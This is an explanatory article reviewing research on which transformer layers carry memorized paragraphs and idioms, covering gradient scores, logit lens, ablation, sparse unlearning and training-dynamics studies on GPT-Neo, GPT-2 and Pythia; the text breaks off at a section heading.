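# Which transformer layers carry signals for recalling memorized paragraphs and idioms

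## What it means for a layer to carry a memorized text

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the next token well across an enormous collection of documents. The weights retain some of those documents so closely that the model can reproduce them word for word, which researchers call memorization. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports that production models recall much of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from the first few tokens of its opening chapter.

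Two smaller cases are easier to study. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model with 125 million weights, the first 50 tokens of a sign-up notice for a Washington newsletter, ending at "promotional offers via email from". The model continued with the name of the magazine, then "You can unsubscribe at any time", then the terms of use, the privacy policy and the reCAPTCHA notice, and got all of the next 50 tokens right. The second case is the three-word prompt "crying over spilt", from *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms* by Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022). Ordinary English would allow "wine", "water" or "juice" as the next word, but the idiom requires "milk".

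Models of this kind are stacks of layers. GPT-Neo 125M has 12, and GPT-2 large, an OpenAI model that Haviv and colleagues tested, has 36. At what depth does a model retrieve the newsletter notice, and at what depth does it retrieve "milk"? This matters partly because someone who knew the location might be able to remove private or copyrighted text without damaging the rest of the model. The published answers differ, partly because the studies define "memorized", "carry" and even "early" differently.

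### How a token becomes a prediction

GPT-Neo and GPT-2 are transformers, the standard design for language models. If the input is "crying over spilt" and each word is one token, the model first looks up each word's embedding, which is a vector, or list of numbers (1,280 of them in GPT-2 large). From then on, each position in the text has its own running vector, called the residual stream, and each layer changes that vector only by adding to it.

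A layer, also called a block, has two parts. Attention comes first. It consists of several heads, each of which computes how much weight the current position should give to itself and to every earlier position, and then adds a correspondingly weighted mix of information from those positions. The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, follows. It transforms the vector at each position separately, with no access to the others; some papers write FFN for it. With h for the running vector, the two steps of layer l, as Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, set them out, are:

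h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attentionₗ(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ₗ + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

The model predicts the fourth word from the vector at the last position, "spilt". Before the first layer, that vector encodes only the word "spilt" and its position in the text. Attention has to bring in information from "crying" and "over" before any layer can respond to the whole phrase. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an output matrix E to get a score, or logit, for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary. Softmax then turns these scores into probabilities. For the newsletter notice, the model runs this procedure 50 times, appending each new token to the input.

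Since layers only add, the final vector is a sum, and so is each score. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) writes the logit of a word w as one term for the embedding, one for every attention part and one for every MLP:

logit(w) = e·h₀ + Σₗ e·aₗ + Σₗ e·mₗ

In this formula, e is the part of the output matrix that belongs to w, and aₗ and mₗ are the vectors that attention and the MLP add at layer l. The formula leaves out the rescaling that models apply to the final vector before the output matrix. In GPT-2 large, the score of "milk" has 73 such terms, each of which can raise or lower it.

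A layer can also matter without directly changing the next token's score. In "crying over spilt milk", for example, an attention head in an early layer might copy "crying" to the last position before "milk". This may not directly raise the score for "milk", but a later MLP that responds to the whole phrase would need the copied information. A memorized text may therefore depend on several layers, so researchers need to define what it means for a layer to carry the text before they search for one.

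### When a text counts as memorized

Most studies of memorized paragraphs use a definition from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022). A string s is extractable with k tokens of context if some k-token string p comes directly before s in the training data, and the model, prompted with p, produces exactly s under greedy decoding, which always chooses the most likely next token. If the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with those digits, the number is extractable.

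Studies commonly use one of two lengths for the prompt and the continuation. Stoehr and colleagues give the model 50 tokens and ask for the next 50, and 50 tokens come to about 25 words in GPT-Neo's training data. Work on Pythia, a family of open models with public training data, mostly uses 32 tokens for each. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) chose 32 to keep the computation feasible, and tested the first 64 tokens of each 2,048-token training sequence. Menta and colleagues use the same lengths for Pythia but give their GPT-Neo models 150 tokens and ask for 50. Prompt length affects how much text can be extracted. Carlini and colleagues extracted 33% of their test sequences from a model with 6 billion weights when the prompt held 50 tokens, and 65% when it held 450. The same text can therefore count as memorized in one study and belong to the comparison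 group in another.

Stoehr and colleagues measure recall by exact match (EM), the number of tokens the model reproduces before its first error, so a fully recited 50-token continuation scores 50. Of the 13,450 paragraphs they drew from GPT-Neo's training data, 442 scored 50, while 12,422 scored 10 or less and served as the non-memorized set. Menta and colleagues use the same name for a yes-or-no measure of whether the whole continuation matches, so a text that fails only at the last token gets the same score as one that fails at the first.

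The strict test misses some memorized text. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) re-ran sequences from a published list of Pythia's memorized text, and 10–20% failed the test. Only a small fraction of the tokens were wrong, probably because of small numerical differences in hardware and code. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by scoring log P(s | p), the log-probability of the true continuation, so that one near-tie between tokens cannot turn a success into a failure.

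The extraction test also counts text that the model could have worked out without memorizing it. Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on different data, and it completed about 6% of them correctly, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. Many of GPT-2's successes were number sequences, repetitions and stock phrases. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab found that Pythia 6.9B could reproduce a list of medical abbreviations before that list had appeared in its training. An extractable paragraph is therefore good evidence of memorization when its wording is arbitrary, but not when the prompt nearly determines the rest.

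Idioms need a different test, because the model has only the last word to predict. A model is unlikely to produce fifty correct tokens in a row by luck, but it often guesses a single next word correctly. Haviv and colleagues therefore set two conditions for the phrase. It must have only one correct ending whatever the surrounding text, and predicting that ending must require the entire prompt. "Crying over spilt" qualifies, since neither "crying over" nor "over spilt" suggests "milk". "It's raining cats and" does not, because "cats" alone suggests "dogs". A model that completes a qualifying phrase has very probably recalled it, and Haviv and colleagues built their idiom dataset on this argument.

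### Gradients, read-outs and ablations

Researchers have looked for the layers involved with three kinds of measurement, and each gives "carry" a different meaning.

The parameter gradient concerns the weights. Let L be the loss on the continuation, the average of −log p over its true tokens, which is small when the model finds the text likely. The gradient ∂L/∂θ is the rate at which L would change if someone altered the weight θ by a tiny amount. Stoehr and colleagues compute it for the weights of every attention head and MLP, then keep the largest absolute value in each component c of each layer l:

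score(l, c) = max |∂L/∂θ|, over all weights θ in component c of layer l

GPT-Neo 125M has 50 kinds of component in each of its 12 layers, and each component in each layer gets a score, for 600 in total. A layer profile shows how these scores vary from the bottom layer to the top. The measurement identifies the weights where a small change would most affect the model's recall of the text, but it does not describe the effect of larger changes. A weight can have a large gradient without being where the text is stored. Because a component's score is the maximum over its weights, a single sensitive weight can determine it.

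The logit lens concerns the running vector. Haviv and colleagues take the vector h at layer l and apply the output matrix to it at once, as if no layers remained:

pₗ = softmax(E hₗ)

The result is a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every layer. They track the probability and rank of the model's final output word, where rank 0 is the top. This shows at which layer "milk" becomes the leading candidate and at which layer it reaches a high probability. The method cannot show information in a form that the output matrix does not decode. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, point out that it amounts to zeroing out whatever the later layers would add. It works reasonably well on GPT-2, but on GPT-Neo 2.7B it produced no interpretable predictions before layer 21. This is a concern because the gradient study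 of paragraphs used a GPT-Neo model. Their tuned lens, in simplified form softmax(E(Aₗhₗ + bₗ)), learns a correction for each layer and gives more reliable readings.

Ablation concerns need: can the model still produce the text with a part switched off? The output of an MLP is a weighted sum of vectors, Σⱼ mⱼvⱼ, and Haviv and colleagues set chosen weights mⱼ to zero and count how often the predicted word changes. Menta and colleagues work on attention. The output of a head is A·V, where V holds the content available at each position and A the share that each position takes from the others. They replace A with the identity matrix I:

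A·V → I·V

Each position then draws only on itself, so the layer stops moving information between positions. Deleting the attention output would be simpler, but it shifts the running vector so far from its usual range that the model produces gibberish. A related method, activation patching, replaces a vector with one from a different prompt.

Even a careful ablation of a low layer can mislead. Menta and colleagues derive bounds suggesting that a disturbance in one layer can grow in the layers above it, so removing a low layer may harm recitation only because it damages the model as a whole. They therefore run general language and reasoning benchmarks alongside the memorization test and look for layers whose removal harms recitation but little else.

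The three measurements may pick out different layers. For example, an attention head in an early layer that retrieves "crying" could have a large gradient, and ablating it could stop the model from predicting "milk", yet the logit lens might not show "milk" until ten layers later.

### Layer numbers and relative depth

Papers also number layers differently. Haviv and colleagues count from 1, while Stoehr and colleagues count from 0, so the attention head they single out in "layer 1" is in the model's second layer. In a 12-layer network, a difference of one layer is about 8% of the depth.

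Terms like "lower" and "deeper" are less precise than layer numbers. Stoehr and colleagues call their layer 1 of 12 low. Haviv and colleagues, describing what happens in the "lower layers", give an example from GPT-2 large that runs up to layer 20 of 36, past the halfway point. Menta and colleagues count layer 20 of 24 in GPT-Neo 1.3B among the later or deeper layers, where "deep" means close to the output. Dividing a layer's position by the total number of layers puts all three on one scale.

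| Study | Model | Layers in question | Share of depth | Description in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stoehr and colleagues | GPT-Neo 125M, 12 layers | layer 1, counted from 0 | 17% | low |
| Haviv and colleagues | GPT-2 large, 36 layers | up to layer 20 | up to 56% | lower |
| Menta and colleagues | GPT-Neo 1.3B, 24 layers | layers 18 to 24 | 75 to 100% | later, deeper |

Relative depth is only a rough guide, since nobody has shown that a layer halfway up a 12-layer model has the same function as one halfway up a 36-layer model. It does help separate differences in terminology from disagreements about how networks behave, and some of the latter remain. Stoehr and colleagues, Haviv and colleagues, and Eichin and colleagues all locate memorization mainly in the lower layers, though they use different methods and kinds of text. Menta and colleagues attribute it primarily to attention in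 the upper layers. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, argue that the depth depends on the text, with lower layers prominent when the model can guess the continuation from the prompt and upper layers when it has to recall it.

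## The case for the lower layers from gradients of memorized paragraphs

The claim that memorized paragraphs depend on the lower layers comes from a March 2024 study of GPT-Neo 125M by Stoehr and colleagues. They chose the smallest GPT-Neo model because it still reproduces a good deal of its training data and, with only 12 layers, is small enough to inspect component by component. Its training data, the Pile, is a public collection of 825 gigabytes of text and code, so they could check each continuation against the original.

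Memorized paragraphs produce smaller gradients in the lower layers than ordinary paragraphs do, but those layers account for a larger share of the total gradient. Later papers usually summarize this result in a single line. Dentan and colleagues describe it as larger gradients in the lower layers for memorized samples, and *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) describes it as more gradient activity there. Readers could easily take these descriptions to mean that the gradients are larger in absolute terms. The distinction between absolute size and share affects how much we can infer from the finding about where recall happens.

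### The paragraphs and their prompts

From a sample of 100-token paragraphs that Carlini and colleagues had drawn from the Pile, Stoehr and colleagues removed those containing certain over-represented words, such as "copyright", "license" and "TripAdvisor". They also removed paragraphs in which fewer than half the tokens were distinct, since many of those were mostly white space. This left 13,450 paragraphs, the most common of which occurs 40,382 times in the Pile. The model recited 442 of them in full, about 3%, and another 586 fell between the memorized and non-memorized sets.

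The model can recite a paragraph perfectly without giving every token a high probability, because the most likely token can still have a modest one. It recites both the Washington newsletter notice and a trademark notice from Major League Baseball without error, with average losses per token of 1.074 and 0.259. These losses correspond to typical probabilities (geometric means) of about 34% and 77%.

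Before examining the weights, Stoehr and colleagues tested which parts of a prompt the recitation depends on. They replaced each of the 50 prompt tokens in turn with a random token and let the model continue. In the newsletter notice, replacing the word "email", about 20 tokens before the end of the prompt, shortened the exact match by 45 tokens. The model then wrote a plausible description of the newsletter, with an invitation to sign up.

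Such sensitive words were often distinctive, and some came early in the prompt. On average, though, tokens near the end of the prompt mattered most, and replacing a single token changed memorized continuations less than non-memorized ones. That difference probably arises because ordinary text has many acceptable continuations of similar probability, so a small change can switch the model from one to another.

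### A smaller gradient with a larger share in the lower layers

Stoehr and colleagues scored each component by its largest absolute gradient and averaged that score over a batch of 50 memorized paragraphs and a batch of 50 non-memorized ones. Each layer has 50 components: two MLP weight matrices and four weight matrices for each of the 12 attention heads. A head's query and key matrices determine where it attends, its value matrix determines what it reads there, and its output matrix writes the result into the residual stream.

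The non-memorized paragraphs had larger gradients overall. This was no surprise, because the size of a gradient depends on how wrong the model is. Take a single token with loss L = −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token and z is that token's logit. As *From Projection to Prediction* (2025) sets out in its account of how training works backwards through a model, the gradient at the logit is:

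∂L/∂z = p − 1

If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.95, the gradient is −0.05. If it gives the token only 0.2, the gradient is −0.8, sixteen times as large. Backpropagation carries this error through the output matrix and down the layers, so every weight's gradient depends on it. The error is small when the model already predicts a paragraph well.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, give the same relation for the weights themselves:

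∇(−log p) = (1 − p) · ∇(−log[p / (1 − p)])

The expression on the right uses the log-odds of the correct token, and the factor 1 − p shrinks the gradient toward zero as the model becomes certain. This affected their own work, which uses gradients to trace a model's answers to the training documents behind them. In one test on a model they had taught invented facts, a simple gradient comparison found 1% of the relevant documents with the ordinary loss and 35% with the log-odds version. The ordinary loss gave almost no weight to the tokens the model knew best. A small gradient on a memorized paragraph therefore doesn't show that the weights are unimportant for recalling it.

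The second difference concerned depth. Memorized paragraphs had relatively more of their gradient in the lower layers and non-memorized paragraphs had relatively more in the higher ones, in both the attention and the MLP components. An example with invented numbers shows how this can be true while every gradient of the memorized paragraph is smaller:

| Layers | Memorized: gradient | Memorized: share | Non-memorized: gradient | Non-memorized: share |
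|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 3 | 50% | 8 | 27% |
| Middle | 2 | 33% | 10 | 33% |
| Upper | 1 | 17% | 12 | 40% |

The lower layers have a smaller gradient for the memorized paragraph than for the other paragraph (3 compared with 8). But they account for half of the memorized paragraph's total gradient of 6, and 27% of the other paragraph's total of 30.

This distinction resolves an apparent contradiction in the paper. In the abstract, Stoehr and colleagues describe the gradients of memorized paragraphs as "larger in lower model layers" than those of non-memorized ones, but in the caption of their main gradient figure, they associate memorized paragraphs with "lower absolute gradients in lower layers". Both statements can be true if the abstract is about how the gradient is distributed across layers and the caption is about its size. A caption in the appendix supports this reading, since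 it mentions both a smaller overall gradient for memorized paragraphs and a tendency toward higher gradients in the lower layers.

The same appendix figure includes the partly memorized paragraphs. Stoehr and colleagues sorted all the paragraphs into four groups, with exact matches of 0–10, 11–29, 30–49 and 50, and summed the gradients for the attention and MLP parts of each layer. The profile shifted smoothly from one group to the next, so the contrast is not an artifact of comparing only the two extremes, and there is no sharp boundary between partly and fully memorized paragraphs.

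### Memorization or confidence?

The smooth shift might also occur because the layer profile follows the model's confidence, which would have nothing specific to do with memorization. The model assigns higher probability to most paragraphs with longer exact matches.

For a single token, confidence alone cannot change the profile in this way. The factor 1 − p multiplies the gradient in every layer by the same amount, so the shares stay as they were. A paragraph is different, because its gradient is an average over 50 tokens, each with its own factor:

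∂L/∂θ = (1/50) Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ) gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the log-odds gradient for token i. Suppose that in a memorized continuation of 50 tokens, the model gives 49 tokens a probability of 0.99 each and the remaining token 0.5. The 49 tokens have a combined weight of 0.49, and the remaining token has a weight of 0.5. If the gᵢ are of similar size, that one token contributes about as much as the other 49 combined. In a non-memorized paragraph, where the model is uncertain about almost every token, the weight is spread more evenly.

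The published profile of memorized paragraphs may thus mainly describe the few places where recitation is least certain, such as the start of a new sentence. If so, the result still holds, but it supports a narrower claim than "the lower layers carry the paragraph". It would help to repeat the measurement with the log-odds loss, which removes the factor 1 − p, and to compare memorized paragraphs with non-memorized ones to which the model assigns equal probability.

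Earlier work on images shows that when gradients are measured also matters. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers on data in which 10% of the labels were deliberately wrong. A network can learn these wrong labels only by memorizing them. They compared each layer's gradients from correctly and wrongly labeled images during training, and found no layer that received notably more from the wrongly labeled ones. The wrongly labeled images contributed about as much gradient as the other 90% of the data.

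Memorized examples had larger gradients than other examples in the image networks but smaller ones in GPT-Neo. This is probably because Maini and colleagues measured the gradients while the image networks were still learning the wrong labels, and so still gave those labels low probabilities. GPT-Neo had finished training, so its gradients give only indirect evidence about which weights learned the text.

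### Unlearning with a thousandth of the weights

If the weights with large gradients really matter for recitation, changing them should stop it. Stoehr and colleagues tested this with a contrastive objective, an idea they adapted from the image work. It asks for two things at once: make a memorized paragraph less likely, and leave everything else alone. Training minimizes

CO = −L(x_M; θ) + D_KL(x_N; θ, θ₀)

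where x_M is a memorized paragraph, x_N is a batch of non-memorized ones, θ is the current set of weights and θ₀ is the original set. Because of the minus sign, lowering the first term raises the loss on the memorized paragraph. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. It is zero as long as the model's predictions for the non-memorized paragraphs have not changed, and it grows as they drift. Stoehr and colleagues repeated the calculation for 50 memorized paragraphs with random batches of the others, leaving out the embeddings, the output matrix and the bias terms.

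The gradient scores from this objective looked much like the earlier ones, as expected from the formula. Before the first update, θ and θ₀ are identical, so the second term is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. As written, the objective's first gradient comes entirely from the memorized paragraphs, and the non-memorized ones affect the result only after the weights have moved. The similar scores therefore do not independently confirm the first profile.

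Updating the weights provides a more useful test. Stoehr and colleagues selected the 0.1% of weights with the largest absolute gradients, at most 125,000 out of 125 million, and trained only these for ten steps with Adam, a standard optimization method. For comparison, they ran the same procedure on all the weights and on a random 0.1%. Ideally, the exact match on memorized paragraphs would fall from 50 to 0, while the model's original continuations of the non-memorized paragraphs would stay the same.

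Updating only the high-gradient weights reduced recitation more than updating all the weights did, and it damaged the other continuations less. Updating a random 0.1% of the weights did not achieve the goal.

The failure of the random weights is weaker evidence than it may seem. In its first steps, Adam moves each weight by a similar distance whatever the size of its gradient, so weights chosen for their large gradients will almost necessarily change the loss faster than a random set of the same size. Updating only the selected weights also did less harm to other text than the full update did. This is stronger evidence, because it suggests that recitation is at least partly separable from the rest of the model's behavior, although changing fewer weights generally disturbs a model less. The selection also took weights regardless of layer. A direct test of the layer claim would update equal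 numbers of lower-layer and upper-layer weights and compare the results.

Stoehr and colleagues then tried to replace the memorized text instead of merely suppressing it. For each paragraph they used the continuation that the model had produced after they changed a word in the prompt, and trained the model to give that continuation to the original prompt:

CO_edit = L(x_P; θ) + D_KL(x_N; θ, θ₀)

In this version, x_P is the original prompt with the alternative continuation, and the first term has a plus sign because the goal is now to lower its loss. Changing only the selected 0.1% of weights again worked about as well as changing all of them, but overwriting was harder than unlearning. A plausible reason is that one wrong token is enough to break a recitation, while overwriting requires the model to produce a whole series of specific tokens. In both experiments, it was difficult to change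 the memorized paragraphs without also affecting the non-memorized ones.

In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) tested whether a model has lost the text after unlearning or has only stopped responding to one prompt. They repeated the sparse method on the same GPT-Neo model, again with ten steps and 0.1% of the weights, and then tried about 1,000 variants of each prompt. Some variants cut tokens from the front or added up to 20 tokens of the true continuation at the end, and others replaced words with similar ones.

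After unlearning, the original prompts still produced 23 correct tokens on average. The best shifted prompt produced 36 and the best reworded prompt 34. For sparse fine-tuning and a simpler method, gradient ascent, the share of sequences the model could still recite in full rose from 22% with the original prompts to 56% with the variants. In one case after gradient ascent, the model garbled a notice from the California courts when given the original prompt, but recited the remainder perfectly when the prompt extended slightly further into the text.

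This test is demanding because it counts the best of roughly a thousand attempts, and the extended prompts give away part of the answer. But a model that had lost the text could not complete it even from a reworded prompt. The high-gradient weights seem to affect whether a particular prompt triggers the recitation, and much of what the model needs to produce the rest of the text remains when they change.

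### The head that attends to rare words

The value matrix of attention head 2 in layer 1, the second of the model's 12 layers, stood out in the gradient scores for both the ordinary loss on memorized paragraphs and the contrastive objective. Stoehr and colleagues call this head the "memorization head" and studied its behavior in two ways.

They first took gradients with respect to the activations, the vectors the model computes while reading a text, rather than the weights. In the newsletter notice, the values that head 2 read from "Washington" and "Subscribe" strongly influenced the loss, while those from neighboring tokens such as "of" and the full stop had little influence. Most of the other heads in the layer showed roughly the opposite pattern. "Email", the word whose replacement had disrupted the recitation, also stood out.

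Then they measured where the head attends when the model produces the first token of a continuation. Heads 3 to 11 in the same layer attended largely to punctuation and common function words, while head 2 attended to "Subscribe", "Washington", "email" and "offers". To see whether this held in general, they counted how often each of 34,562 distinct tokens occurred in their collection of paragraphs. They then ranked the 50 prompt tokens of every paragraph from rarest to most common and added up each head's attention to each rank. For head 2, the correlation between attention and token frequency was −0.97, so rarer tokens received more attention. The correlation would probably be weaker for individual tokens, because pooling attention over many paragraphs averages out the variation between them.

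Stoehr and colleagues suggest how such a head might help with recitation. The model could build a signature for each paragraph, a "bag of its rare words", and use it to look up the stored text. For the newsletter notice, the signature might contain "Washington", "Subscribe" and "email". This would explain why a single changed word can disrupt 45 tokens of text. It would also explain why a component so near the input would matter, since the lookup would have to happen before later layers could use what it retrieved. They present this as a hypothesis, and their experiments do not test the lookup step.

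The head's job may not be specific to memorization. The −0.97 comes from all the paragraphs in the collection, the great majority of which are not memorized. Similar heads also appear in models with quite different tasks. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) studied the part of a translation model that reads the source sentence. In every model they tested, the most important head in the first layer pointed to the least frequent words. In models trained on film subtitles, it picked out the rarest token 66% of the time and one of the two rarest 83% of the time, excluding sentences made up entirely of very common words. Rare words reveal a lot about a text's topic, so a head that collects them is useful for many purposes, and a memorized paragraph may just rely on it more heavily.

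The signature also cannot be a fixed list of words, at least in larger models. The first *Harry Potter* book opens with Mr and Mrs Dursley of number four, Privet Drive, who are proud to be "perfectly normal, thank you very much". Huang and colleagues gave Pythia 6.9B altered versions of this sentence. The model still finished it correctly when the couple became Mr and Mrs Slytherin of number twenty-one. It also did so for Mr and Mrs Weasley "residing at four Privet Drive", but not for Mr and Mrs Weasley "of number four, Privet Drive". Swapping in related words preserved the recitation more often than random ones did. If the model uses a signature, it must be more abstract than the rare words.

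### How far the result reaches

Stoehr and colleagues report that memorization is spread across many layers and components, though somewhat more in the lower layers, and that one attention head stands out. When they patched activations between memorized paragraphs and altered versions of them, they identified still other components. They also acknowledge that researchers disagree about how much gradients can explain.

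A method that does not use gradients also supports the case for the lower layers. Huang and colleagues trained two copies of Pythia 160M, another 12-layer model, from the same checkpoint and on almost the same data. The only difference was that the first copy was also trained on a set of new passages often enough to memorize them. They then transferred internal vectors from the first copy to the second and looked for cases in which the second copy produced the next memorized token. For each attention and MLP part, they measured how often the second copy could still produce that token when the part used the second copy's own weights, which had never been trained on the passage.

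In most layers, the untrained parts succeeded more than half the time. This means that much of what the model uses to recite a passage is ordinary language processing, which both copies share. The figure dropped to around 30% for the MLPs in layers 1 and 3 and the attention parts in layers 1 and 4, counting from 0. These parts, all in the lower half of the model, had changed most in ways that mattered for the memorized text. But even there the untrained parts sometimes succeeded, and Huang and colleagues conclude that it would be hard to isolate the memorized information fully, even for one token.

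The other limitation is that GPT-Neo 125M is tiny by current standards. A small model may have to concentrate a function in one head that a larger model can spread over several. A later study of Pythia by Eichin and colleagues partly supports this. Switching off a single head in the first layer removed most recitation in a model with 1 billion weights, but they found no such head in models with 1.4 billion or more.

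## The case for the lower layers from the course of training

Stoehr and colleagues studied a model that had finished training. In September 2026, Eichin and colleagues tried to observe the learning by following memorized sequences as Pythia models trained. They also found that the lower layers were the most involved, and proposed an explanation for why most texts must occur many times before a model can recite them.

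Pythia suits this kind of study because Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained its eight model sizes on the same public data in the same order and saved 154 checkpoints (copies of the weights) for each. Eichin and colleagues used six of the sizes, from 160 million to 6.9 billion weights. Their main case was Pythia-1B, which has 16 layers with 8 attention heads each. It was trained for 143,000 steps, each on a batch of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens.

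### Recited and recollected sequences

Eichin and colleagues sorted sequences by whether they were extractable, meaning the final model could reproduce them, and by how often they occur in the training data. Extractable sequences are called recited if they occur more than five times and recollected if they occur at most five times. Two control groups cover the same frequency ranges with sequences that are not extractable. Each group had 32 sequences, cut to their first 64 tokens. A filter removed code and repeating patterns, so the samples resemble ordinary prose.

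The terms come from Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, who found that recited prose was mostly web boilerplate, religious texts and legal language such as software licenses. Low loss helps to distinguish memorized from non-memorized sequences when there are few copies, and they set the threshold at six copies because the difference between the two was greatest there in Pythia 12B. They left out Pythia 160M because its list of memorized sequences looked anomalous, which is a reason for caution about that model, the smallest that Eichin and colleagues tested.

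A model may have trained many times on text that counts as appearing "at most five times". These Pythia models went through their data about one and a half times, so a sequence with five copies may have come up to ten times in training. The count also includes only exact copies. When Huang and colleagues inspected the rarest sequences that Pythia 6.9B had apparently memorized, 54% were templates whose variable parts usually appeared in the prompt. Another 21% differed from other texts only in spacing, punctuation or wording. The rest continued a pattern, such as a number series, or combined common patterns. Some recollected sequences may therefore have many near-copies in the data.

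In Pythia-1B, the loss on recited sequences fell below that of the controls by step 256, and the loss on recollected sequences by step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. By step 10,000, the model ranked the correct token first more than 80% of the time in memorized sequences, almost double the rate for the controls. Its score on a test of basic grammar leveled off at about the same time, so much of the memorization happened while the model was still learning English.

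### How one update changes the loss on a text

A training step changes the weights from θ to θ′ = θ − u, where u is the update that the optimizer subtracts. Let ℓ(θ; x) be the loss on a text x. If the step were tiny, the loss would change by the gradient times the change in the weights, multiplied weight by weight and added up. Real steps are larger, and the gradient changes along the way. Eichin and colleagues therefore average the gradient over the straight line from θ to θ′. With Φ(x) for this average, the change in loss is exactly an inner product:

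ℓ(θ′; x) − ℓ(θ; x) = −Φ(x) · u

In practice they approximate the average with 100 points along the line. In *ExPLAIND*, the paper that introduced the method, Eichin, Du and colleagues (2025) tested how many points it needs. On a small transformer that does modular addition, 10 points reproduced 75% of the model's answers and 100 points reproduced all of them.

The update u is itself a sum. It contains a contribution from every sequence in the batch, a momentum term left over from earlier batches, and weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights toward zero. The change in loss therefore splits into one influence for each source. For a source ρ with contribution u_ρ, the influence on text x is:

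I_ρ(x) = −Φ(x) · u_ρ = −‖Φ(x)‖ · ‖u_ρ‖ · cos(Φ(x), u_ρ)

The factor ‖Φ(x)‖ is the sensitivity, or how strongly the loss on x changes when the weights move, and ‖u_ρ‖ is the size of the update. The cosine is the alignment, which ranges from −1 to 1. When it is positive, the update lowers the loss on x and the model learns the text, whereas a negative alignment raises the loss and the model starts to forget it. If the alignment is zero, the update may change the model a good deal without affecting the loss on x.

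Eichin and colleagues use the term self-alignment when the source is another occurrence of x itself. With plain gradient descent and a tiny step, self-alignment would always be 1, because the text's gradient appears on both sides. Pythia was trained with Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by its typical recent size and so turns the update away from the original gradient. The gradient also shifts as the rest of the batch moves the weights. High self-alignment means that these two effects distort the text's own learning signal relatively little.

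An inner product is a sum over weights, so it can be split by layer. The contribution of layer r to the alignment is:

cos_r = Φ_r(x) · u_r / (‖Φ(x)‖ · ‖u‖)

Here Φ_r and u_r contain only the entries for the weights in layer r. If the lower, middle and upper layers contributed 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, the whole model's alignment would be 0.35. The lengths in the denominator are computed over the whole model, so a layer can contribute a lot either because the directions match well there or because the gradient and the update are large there. Sensitivity and alignment by layer are therefore not independent evidence.

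### A simulated history

The published checkpoints lack the running averages that Adam keeps during training, and they are too far apart to reconstruct every step. Eichin and colleagues therefore simulated one update at each of 33 checkpoints. They took 1,024 sequences from the end of the training data, inserted the sequences under study, and computed how the resulting batch would change the weights. The results show what an occurrence of the text would have done at that point in training, rather than the effects of its actual occurrences.

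The simulation leaves out momentum and estimates typical gradient sizes from 256 other sequences. Eichin and colleagues calculate that this estimate distorts the update by about 4% if the gradient noise is Gaussian, and by less than 10% if extreme values are fairly common.

The simulation's lack of momentum may matter more. When Huang and colleagues trained Pythia models on a new passage only once, recall kept improving for 25 to 100 steps, probably because of momentum. A one-step simulation misses this delayed learning. Still, its main result on depth agrees with Huang and colleagues' finding that the parts of Pythia 160M that changed most were in its lower half.

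### The lower layers and the MLPs

The four groups differed most clearly in alignment. The figures below are for Pythia-1B over most of training.

| Group | Copies in the data | Self-alignment | Alignment with other training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recited | more than 5 | 0.3 to 0.4 | increasingly negative from step 256 |
| Recollected | at most 5 | about 0.25 | near 0 |
| Duplicated control | more than 5 | about 0.18 | near 0 |
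| Control | at most 5 | about 0.18 | near 0 |

Training once more on a recited sequence thus moves the weights in a direction that suits that sequence about twice as well as the same step does for a control sequence. To check whether such differences separate memorized from other text, Eichin and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the 128 sequences. At step 10,000, the loss alone classified 84.4% of them correctly, and adding the alignments, sensitivity and update size raised this to 90.6%, a gain of eight sequences. Self-alignment received little weight when the loss was included, so much of its information may reflect how well the model already predicts the text.

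Memorized sequences were most sensitive to changes in the lower layers throughout training, and self-alignment was also highest there. The MLPs contributed the most self-alignment for both memorized groups, about twice as much as for the controls. The attention weights that produce queries, keys and values also contributed far more for memorized text than for the controls. The input embeddings contributed the most for the controls, and about as much as the MLPs for recollected sequences.

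This result is clearer evidence about learning than the GPT-Neo gradients, and the controls make it more specific to memorization. It is still a tendency, since Eichin and colleagues found influences throughout the model. Some of the emphasis on the lower layers may also not be specific to memorization. When Eichin, Du and colleagues applied the method to EuroLLM, a multilingual model with 1.7 billion weights, the lower and middle layers gained influence over general text after step 60,000.

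Recited sequences had the highest sensitivity of the four groups, which seems to conflict with the gradient study, where memorized paragraphs had smaller gradients than others in GPT-Neo. However, the two studies measured different quantities. Stoehr and colleagues computed the loss on the continuation alone, which the model predicts well, while Eichin and colleagues included the prompt, which may contain much less predictable tokens. Stoehr and colleagues also used the largest gradient in each component, whereas Eichin and colleagues used a norm that combines all the gradients.

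### Why recited text needs repetition

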